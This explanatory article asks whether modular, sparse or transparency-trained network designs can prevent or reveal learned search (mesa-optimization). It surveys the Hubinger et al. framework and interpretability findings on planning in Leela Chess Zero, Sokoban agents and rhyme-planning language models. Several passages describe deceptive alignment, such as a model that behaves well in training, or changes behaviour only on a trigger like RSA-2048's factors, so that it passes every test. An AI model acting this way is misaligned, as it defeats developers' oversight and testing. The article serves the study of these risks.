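# Can modular and readable neural network designs keep hidden search from forming?

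## What is hidden learned optimization, and how could a network's structure block it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers choose the network's general shape and a score for how well it does its job, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the score is good. Because this procedure acts only on results, the finished network may produce them by a method its builders never planned. One possible method is search, in which a process inside the network generates or compares candidate plans or answers and picks whichever rates highest on some internal standard. Safety researchers call this learned optimization, or learned search. It worries them because the internal standard can differ from the score the engineers chose, and the difference may not show in the network's ordinary behaviour. Some researchers propose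 structuring the network, through its design or training, so that such a search cannot form, or so that people can see it when it does.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each weight sets how strongly one simple unit, a neuron, affects another. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting values are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed once training ends.

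Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. It calculates, for every weight at once, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error on a batch of examples, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats these steps a very large number of times.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Each token then becomes a list of numbers (768 in the small version of GPT-2), which is the start of the residual stream. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result to it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) expresses the stream at any layer as the exact sum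 of the token's initial numbers, numbers that encode its position, and the output of every earlier component.

All the components therefore share one channel. These are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which work on one position at a time. Wang counts about 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small between a component that writes to the channel and one that reads from it, and the trained weights determine the strength of each. In an ordinary transformer, only the order of the layers restricts which components can pass information to which others.

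### A robot with three modules

The structural alternative could, for example, use three networks to control a warehouse robot that carries parcels to a loading bay. The perception module receives camera images and outputs a short list of numbers giving the positions of the robot, the loading bay, the battery charger and any nearby obstacles. The route module receives only that list and outputs two numbers, the coordinates of the next point to drive to. The motor module receives those coordinates and readings from the wheels, and sets the power of the motors. Engineers train all three together, with one point for every parcel that reaches the bay.

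"Module" here means a part that does one identifiable job (functional modularity). The word can also mean a part with dense internal connections and sparse connections to the rest of the network (structural modularity). The robot's designers have guaranteed structural modularity and hope for functional modularity too. The short list and the pair of coordinates are interfaces, the sets of values that one module passes to another.

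### Optimizers, base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The standard vocabulary for the problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A planning algorithm that compares routes is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, which searches through possible weights.

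Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as a contrasting example. A cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, and one could describe it as if it maximized the amount of water held in, but it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose a cap. Hubinger and colleagues place most image classifiers in the same category as the cap, because training has optimized them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves. On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and its inputs and outputs are not enough to tell.

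Two searches can then happen at once. The base optimizer is the training procedure, and the base objective is the score it uses, which for the robot is parcels delivered. If the trained model also runs its own search, guided by an objective represented inside it, the model is a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to suggest a level below the training procedure. The term refers to the whole trained model, and they explicitly warn against picturing a small agent that has formed in one part of the network. This matters for anyone who hopes to deal with mesa-optimizers one module at a time.

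The mesa-objective is whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores in training, not one that anyone wrote down, and several objectives may have done equally well. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives one point for reaching a door, but on those mazes an objective that gives one point for reaching something red fits just as well. In mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, the agent may still go to the doors, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. They call a mesa-optimizer of the latter kind pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

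The robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the battery charger is next to the loading bay in the training warehouse. A route module that searches for short paths to the charger will deliver parcels there just as well as one that searches for short paths to the bay. But if the robot is then installed in a building where the charger is far from the bay, it will take parcels to the wrong place.

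A simple learned habit of steering towards the charger would cause the same first mistake without any search, but search is more flexible. If a forklift blocks the way to the charger, the habit may fail, whereas search can find another route, including one that never came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures both carry over to the real world, because these could take extreme actions their designers never had in mind. They acknowledge an assumption here, since it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

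### Why the search can stay hidden

The two levels fit into a pair of formulas, which Hubinger and colleagues give for the simplified case of a mesa-optimizer that searches perfectly:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The left formula describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best by the base objective. The right formula describes the trained network, which picks the policy that does best by its own objective, the mesa-objective. Because the mesa-objective does not appear in the left formula, training can change it only through the behaviour it leads to, so two internal algorithms that behave alike on the training examples get the same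 score.

Very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. If the robot has only ever worked in one building, its route module might use a memorised table of turns, a set of rules of thumb, or a real search over paths, and all three could output the same coordinates. Even when a system is known to run a search, its objective can remain ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment where pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else lights it. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

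More testing reveals a wrong objective only if the tests include a situation where it leads to different behaviour from the right one. The essay *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* gives an extreme example using RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody had factored as of 2020. No training run that year could have shown a network the factors, but the network might encounter them some day in the real world. A mesa-optimizer that acted differently only when it saw them would pass every test its developers could set. Hubinger and colleagues describe a further problem they call deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave during training as though it had the right one.

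Developers have every weight in a network, but the weights mean very little to a human reader. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, separate behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm from the network's parts. Mechanistic work is harder when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, rather than monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. A search inside such a network would be hard to recognize. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the lack of a precise general definition of "optimizer" made it harder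 still to judge any given model, although researchers have since found search in some trained networks.

### Four ways to use structure

The first group of proposals divides the network into separate modules, as in the robot. Engineers can wire the parts separately from the start or add a term to the training score that penalises connections between groups of neurons. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, explains why this appeals to anyone who wants to read a network as a multi-step program. Each part would have to carry out a distinct subroutine and work independently enough for people to understand it in isolation. In the robot, engineers hope that the perception module will handle only perception and that any planning will happen in the one place where they expect it.

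Other designers focus on what passes between the parts. The essay *Internal interfaces are a high priority interpretability* argues that two specialised modules that work together must develop a consistent message format, or the receiver could not act on the messages. Anyone who decoded the format could then read every message and edit messages with fewer side effects than editing weights would cause. A narrow interface goes further by fixing the format in advance. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must first predict a set of named concepts and then compute its answer from those predictions. The robot's pair of coordinates is a very tight bottleneck that, in theory, has room only for a destination.

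Sparse and expert-routed designs limit how much of the network takes part in any one computation. Weight sparsity does this by setting most connections to exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. A mixture of experts instead uses a small router to select which few of its many sub-networks, called experts, run for each token. Gao and colleagues point out that such a model still counts as dense in their sense, because nearly all its weights are nonzero. Each expert may be as tangled inside as an ordinary network.

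The remaining approach makes readability itself a goal of training. Most interpretability methods are applied to a finished model. Bereska and Gavves distinguish these from "intrinsic" methods, which are applied while the model is still learning. *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* proposes to regularise for transparency, which means adding a penalty to the training score for being hard to understand, ideally with little or no loss in performance. It cites the example of a penalty that keeps a network close to something a small decision tree could represent. These families overlap, and the work of Gao and colleagues belongs in this one too, since they imposed sparsity to get circuits that people could follow. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour.

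### Prevention and visibility

People make two claims about designs like these. The prevention claim is that learned search will not form in a network with the right structure, or at least not in the parts where nobody wants it. The visibility claim is that search may form, but the structure lets people find it and read its objective.

A network can be readable without being free of search, and the reverse is also possible. An ordinary image classifier may well contain no search and still be close to unreadable. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the opposite case, systems with hard-coded optimization, in which engineers write the search procedure and the network learns only the objective. If the robot's designers put a conventional path-planning program inside the route module, everyone would know where the search was, but the design would not have prevented it, and the learned objective could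 still be wrong.

The strongest evidence for prevention would be an argument that the structure cannot carry out search at all. Hubinger and colleagues give a clear but impractical example, the tabular model, which learns a separate answer for every possible input. It can never be a mesa-optimizer because it compares nothing when it runs. Where no such argument exists, the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers would need a task on which ordinary networks demonstrably develop search, because otherwise there is nothing to prevent. They would also need a version of the network with the added structure that performs about as well, since one that performs much worse may be too weak to search. Finally, they would need a detection method that has already found search where it exists, since an unproven method may miss it.

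To show that a structured network makes its computation visible, someone has to examine the network, say what it computes, and turn out to be right. Gao and colleagues show how to check this, although their tasks were small Python code-completion exercises, none of which required search. They used ablation, which means removing or freezing parts of a network to see how its behaviour changes. When they froze each part outside a circuit at its average activation, the network still did the task, and when they deleted only the circuit, performance fell badly. They also used one circuit to predict errors. The circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected longer lists to dilute the signal and cause errors, and the complete network did make those errors.

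The standard is stricter for learned search, because an engineer has to identify the search before the behaviour goes wrong. If she watches the robot's pair of coordinates in the training warehouse, she will see the robot head for the corner where the bay and the charger stand side by side, as it should. To show that the robot's structure makes its search visible, she would have to work out from the inside of the route module that the target was the charger, before anyone moved the robot to the second building. Even then, reading the module would not by itself prevent anything. *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* describes this kind of understanding as a filter, which keeps dangerous systems out of use only if developers run the check and act on the result.

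## Which conditions for learned search does the architecture control?

Whether training produces a search depends partly on the task. Simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network doesn't need search there, whereas the best chess and Go programs of 2019 looked ahead through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues list features of the task and of the training set-up, including the architecture, that make learned search more or less likely. Their arguments are theoretical, and they deliberately offered no demonstrations. They expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

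Variety is the most important property of the task. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that a model that must respond well to many different inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for each situation, even if it only predicts the next word. Engineers who want a general-purpose system can do little to reduce the variety of the whole task, but they can limit how much of it each part of the network handles. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for entire products, with many narrow AI services instead of one general system.

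### A toy model of tuning and search

Hubinger and colleagues measure "optimization power" in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Ten bits narrow about a thousand candidate policies down to one. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them while it runs, by searching. The model describes the best division between the two:

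$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

N is the number of different situations, or instances, and the model assumes that each needs a completely different policy. P is the total optimization power of training, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network does x bits of search on each instance it meets, and f(x) is the optimization power needed to build a network capable of that much search. The remaining P − f(x) goes into tuning and is divided equally among the N instances. The network can apply all its search to the current instance, so x is not divided by N. The sum is the total number of bits applied to each instance, and "arg max" means the value of x that makes this sum largest, which is called x*. The condition on the right keeps f(x) from exceeding P.

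An extra bit of search is therefore worth building as long as training needs fewer than N bits to build it. Search becomes more useful as the task becomes more varied.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified, so this example uses an invented function, f(x) = x², and invented values, P = 10,000 bits and N = 100 instances. The best x is then 50 bits. Building that much search takes 2,500 bits, and the remaining 7,500 provide 75 bits of tuning per instance. Search and tuning together give each instance 125 bits. If the engineers could forbid search, all 10,000 bits would go into tuning, and each instance would get 100.

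If we divide the network into ten modules, each with a tenth of the training and a tenth of the instances, then each module has P = 1,000 and N = 10. The best x falls to 5, which takes 25 bits to build, and each instance gets 97.5 bits of tuning and 5 of search, for a total of 102.5. The modules still search, but forbidding search would now lose 2.5 bits per instance instead of 25, so a weak pressure against search might be enough to prevent it. The modular design also does worse than the single network because it loses most of the benefit of search.

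A router also has to send each instance to the right module, and it may have to handle all 100 instances. If it has its own 1,000 bits of training, the best x would again be 50, but that would take 2,500 bits. The largest x it can reach is about 31.6, the square root of 1,000. The sum is still rising there, so the router does best by putting all its training into search, which yields 31.6 bits per instance, compared with 10 from tuning alone. The split has reduced the pull towards search inside the modules but left a strong one in the router.

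This matters more when the routing is harder. Picking one module out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits, which tuning can easily supply. Picking a sequence of nine modules takes about 30 bits, which search can supply but tuning can't. A router that only sorts inputs is therefore much less worrying than one that decides which skills to use and in what order.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model rests on many questionable assumptions. Real instances overlap, so tuning for one often helps with others, and N is then smaller than it looks. They concede that N also depends on how finely one divides the environment. They also assume that f does not depend on N, on the grounds that search is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. But efficient searches usually exploit the structure of their problem. For example, finding the longest route is easy on a map of one-way streets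 with no loops and very hard on maps in general. If one search procedure for 100 unrelated instances takes far more tuning to build than one for ten similar instances, a specialised module could be a better place for search than the single network.

The most serious omission in Hubinger and colleagues' formula is the computation that search uses, though they note that a network's computing power limits x. The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that a modern network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, so whatever it uses for search it cannot use for a better policy. The essay concludes that training is much less likely to produce search than safety researchers commonly believe, except on tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit and so no shortcut that uses less computation.

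### Capacity, memory and running time

Model capacity is the range of algorithms that training could find in a network. A wider range is more likely to include search. Modules and sparse connections reduce the capacity of each part, which should make search less likely, but Hubinger and colleagues also describe an opposite effect. When a network is small for its task, training tends to favour compressed policies, which get more performance out of the available weights, and search can be one of these. A small module may therefore lack the capacity for search, or it may search because it lacks the capacity to store the answers. If it does search, its objective is also more likely to be only an approximation of the base objective, because it may lack the capacity to represent the real one.

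Some searches need few layers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers on a route-finding task. Given a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, the network had to output the next point on a path to the goal. Tracing the computation in the trained networks showed that they worked out, for all the points at once, which other points each could reach. Each layer joined stretches of path from the layer before, so the number of points a network could search grew exponentially with its number of layers. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the number of layers needed to tell whether two points are connected grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If every layer doubles the distance, six layers cover paths of about 64 links and three layers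 about eight. Splitting a network into shallow modules therefore sharply reduces how far this kind of search can reach, but even a three-layer module could look several steps ahead.

Depth firmly limits search only if the network must finish in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to form more easily in networks that can save and recall information, such as recurrent networks, which feed earlier values back in. Saparov and colleagues tested a version of this by letting their transformers write out intermediate steps, as language models do in a chain of thought. The task then needed only a constant number of layers and was easier to teach, but the networks still struggled with larger graphs.

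Narrow interfaces limit memory when information passes through them only once. The warehouse robot's route module can pass on only a pair of coordinates, which leaves almost no room for a half-finished plan. If the engineers let that module read its own previous outputs, or let modules call each other in a loop, the network regains some memory because each pass can carry a few numbers forward.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, since training would then do more of the work in advance. Ordinary networks limit running time but don't penalize it below that limit, because a pass through the layers takes equally long whatever the weights are. A mixture of experts lowers the limit by running only a few experts for each token. Hubinger and colleagues call time pressure a "double-edged sword" because it also affects what a search aims at. If evolution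 had made children care only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain can decide much faster. Similarly, a mesa-optimizer that forms under time pressure is more likely to pursue a convenient proxy for the base objective.

The extreme case of such pressure is the smallest possible circuit, a network of logic gates. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether such circuits could still contain a hidden process with aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) then gave a reason for caution. Suppose that for some tasks, such as classifying an image according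 to a supplied set of examples, the fastest method is to train a model on the spot and run it, and that on one of these tasks the resulting model behaves deceptively. The smallest circuit for all the tasks combined will then contain the training method and will produce the deceptive model when that task comes up. The pressure makes the training method fast, but it does not apply to the models that the method finds.

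A commenter replied that the fastest program might instead identify which task it faces and run a ready-made policy for it, which in effect makes it a router with modules. Hubinger answered that stored policies take more resources with every task added, while a learning algorithm takes about the same amount per problem, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm should need less. As in the toy model, modules replace search only when there are few enough kinds of problem to prepare for each one separately.

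### Do sparse connections favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections and weight-sharing (using the same weights in several places) among the architectural constraints that bias training towards simple solutions. They also argue that a bias towards simplicity favours compressed policies such as mesa-optimizers, whose weights only have to store how to find a good action, not the action for every case. In a long and complicated maze, for instance, a list of every turn takes a long description, while a general path-finding procedure takes a fairly short one. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a program that can solve any maze even though it only ever saw one. Together, these claims imply that removing connections to make a network readable, as in weight-sparse transformers, could also make search more likely.

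On this argument, sparsity favours search when the task is varied enough that stored answers take up more space than a method of finding them. Suppose the robot's warehouse has 200 junctions and 400 corridors. If every parcel goes to the same bay, a table with one turn for each junction needs 200 entries, fewer than the list of 400 corridors that a search would use. If parcels can go to any junction, the table needs nearly 40,000 entries, while the search still needs only the 400 corridors and its procedure. A dense route module might have room for the larger table, while a sparse one might have room only for the search.

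The argument relies on a sparse network being much the same thing as a short description, which is doubtful. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training selects for short descriptions only weakly, if at all. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that the length of a description depends on the language, and that any preference among hypotheses can be written as a preference for short descriptions in a suitable language. A loop that takes two lines of code may need new weights in every layer of a transformer, because the layers do not share weights. Each of those copies counts against a limit on the number of connections, whereas sharing weights between layers would let the loop repeat with almost no extra weights. Limiting connections and sharing weights, which Hubinger and colleagues group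 together, could therefore have opposite effects on a search that repeats the same step many times.

The case against sparse connections is plausible but unproven, and theory is unlikely to settle it soon. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes choosing an architecture for a given dataset as still largely trial and error, and leaves it to future research to work out how to turn a desired bias into an architecture. The strongest support for the worry comes from the essay that rejects the original argument. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* claims that people associate search with simplicity because human programmers write short, readable programs, and the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some form of explicit search. On that view, ordinary training has little bias towards search, but training for readability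 might introduce one. The essay even suggests that an agent trained end to end could be safer than a system that writes C code on request.

Compression can also come from what Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to be compressed into a much smaller description. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and has no such funnel. This difference is one reason to be careful with the popular comparison between training and the evolution of human planning. Another, which Pope (2023) gives in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that animals learn over billions of steps within their lifetimes, lose all of that learning when they die, and pass on only slight changes in the balance of traits.

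A narrow interface between modules limits the information that passes between them while the network runs, but training can still set the weights on both sides directly, so the interface is not an information funnel in this sense. A modular network would have a funnel if its engineers generated all the modules from one small shared description, which would increase the pressure towards compressed policies.

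### Whether training can reach a search

A search algorithm that would score very well may still never form, because gradient descent makes small changes that mostly have to improve the score as they go, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of arriving at a particular algorithm this way its reachability.

Saparov and colleagues found that the training data can determine whether a network learns to search reliably, even when its architecture can support search. They trained the same six-layer design on different sets of graphs with up to 41 points. Randomly generated graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and after 883 million such examples the network still did badly on longer searches. When they balanced the examples across search lengths and removed the clues that made shortcuts work, the network became almost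 perfect. Larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. These were tiny transformers trained on a single task, so the results do not show what today's large models can learn.

Modules can make it harder or easier for training to produce a search. If one module has to propose options and another has to predict their results, neither is much use until both exist and share a working message format. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to develop the parts with the fewest dependencies first, which should slow down any search spread across a narrow interface. Sparse wiring probably slows it down too, since training has fewer connections to improve gradually. But the robot's perception module provides a clean list of positions, which is much of what a planner needs, so the engineers have already built part of the search and the route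 module only has to learn the rest.

### If search is the wrong thing to look for

All these conditions concern explicit search, and researchers disagree about what that means. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" to mean comparing candidates, and considers a process more search-like the more candidates it compares. John Wentworth, whose arguments the essay disputes, counts any general method for solving problems as search, with comparing candidates one by one as only the crudest form. A person who considers a few possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies is searching by Wentworth's definition, but hardly at all by the essay's.

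The choice affects how much a structural safeguard would achieve. A shallow module with no memory may steer reliably towards the wrong target even if it cannot compare many candidates. The essay explicitly allows that training could produce control, in which a system, like a thermostat, measures how far it is from a target and acts to close the gap. It also allows for hierarchical control, in which one controller sets targets for another. The robot's route and motor modules are already arranged this way, so engineers could rule out search in both and the robot could still drive to the charger.

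## What does learned search look like in networks where it has been found?

Training has produced some form of planning in a chess network, in agents that play a puzzle game, and in several language models, although nobody built a planner into any of them. These cases are the best available examples of what a structural barrier would have to stop. Researchers still disagree about how to describe them, because a large collection of rules of thumb can produce much of the same behaviour.

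To tell the two apart, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as a later chess move, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it. Researchers can also intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In activation patching, a common intervention, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other.

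### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional, hand-written search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the hand-written search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in a single pass. Even without the search, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600. It learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version had run, so training rewarded it for reaching the same answers as a search, although nobody designed it to search internally.

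The rival explanation is that Leela recognises promising patterns on the current board, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions where recognising patterns would probably not be enough to find the right move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. For patching, they made a small change to each board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's.

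In these puzzles, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. When Jenner and colleagues patched that square at layer 10, the odds of the correct first move fell on average by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Measured in log odds, every other square had less than a third of that effect, except the altered square and the square where the first move landed.

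An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just one of them to zero in this head reduced the probability of the correct move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% in a copy of the network with random weights.

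Patterns on the current board can't easily explain all of this. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

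Look-ahead can also compete with rules of thumb inside one network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It argues that learned priors override it. If so, a wrong move is poor evidence that a network has no search.

### Planning routes for boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. The usual version has three layers that run three times for every move, and it carries its memory from one move to the next. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square of the board. The network learns from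 rewards for solving levels and has no built-in planner or model of how boxes move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained a probe to predict, from the numbers the network stored for one square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. In the second layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. A probe given only the square's contents scored at most 0.31.

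When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board, the arrows formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. This change is the main evidence for evaluation, but it is weaker than the other evidence because it depends on people interpreting examples.

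The evidence that the agent acts on its plans is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's directions to the activations to make the plan avoid the short route. Doing this in the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

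In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of a DRC network's algorithm from its weights. Their work is the best evidence that the agent plans, rather than following a complicated set of habits that looks like planning. The network's stored numbers form 96 channels, each with one value for every square, and 59 of these channels hold the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. One set of weights starts paths next to the boxes and targets, and another extends them one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

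To test this account, the researchers erased the memory of the 59 path channels, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level, which it could not have done by recalling memorised positions.

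In a sense, the network is both searching and following heuristics. Each step is a simple local rule, such as "extend this path by one square", and the search comes from repeating these rules while paths compete. This is a problem for any proposal that would allow heuristics but prevent search, since each part may look harmless on its own.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To see how it did this, they trained an additional network that breaks the model's activations down into more readable features. They report that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line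 break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did this at the line break. When they added a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, often restructuring the whole line to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

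Smaller, openly available models seem to plan ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the Qwen-3 family and set two requirements for planning. The model's representation of a planned word must cause it to write that word later, and must also shape the words that come before it. The 14-billion-parameter version meets both in short sentences. When it has to name someone who handles financial records, features for "accountant" make it write "an" rather than "a". In couplets it mostly meets only the first. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The model retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only when it was near the end of the second.

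Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can mislead by finding information that a model does not use. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after it. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases, though the margin of error was wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in the other models, which held the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, and drew on the rhyming word itself instead.

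Studies disagree somewhat about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, changed both the planned rhyme and the words leading up to it in all of them. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change, but they applied a stricter test, which was whether the new words made the new rhyme easier to reach. This may explain part of the difference. Their models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did slightly better on that test than the smaller ones. They suspect that planning develops late because it is hard to learn, and that reinforcement learning may encourage it because a model's own earlier words then affect its later results. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to larger models with a lot of that training.

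None of the rhyming experiments demonstrates search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Claude had two candidate words available, but no experiment shows it comparing the lines each word would lead to.

### One place or many?

Search in Leela is spread across the network, which makes it harder to confine to one module. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks, spread fairly evenly through all 15 layers. Blocking the ones that traced the consequences of the later move typically had a large effect on Leela's choice. The usual DRC network also holds its plan in all three layers. The rhyme mechanism in Gemma-3-27B is more compact, since five heads in two layers provide about 90% of the effect available at the line break. But those heads only copy a sound from one word to the next position, a much simpler job than comparing plans.

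A recurrent loop helps learned search but isn't necessary. Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks in a row and no loop. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and its plans for its own movements until about the sixteenth, so it seems to have used extra layers in place of extra rounds. They call this evidence preliminary, and in two of the four levels they illustrate, the agent had no working plan by the tenth layer. Leela has no loop either. In Claude, the plan forms at the line break, and the model can access it there through attention when processing later words, so removing loops between layers would not remove that kind of memory.

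It would also help if the candidates, the evaluation and the objective were separate parts that engineers could inspect individually. The candidates are the easiest to find. In the DRC network, they are paths that engineers can read from the channels. The evaluation is mixed in with them, because the strength of a path's activation both marks the route and determines whether the network chooses it.

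The objective is even harder to locate. Some channels mark the target squares, but the preference for short routes isn't explicitly represented anywhere. Although training penalized the agent slightly for every step, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path values don't depend on length. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

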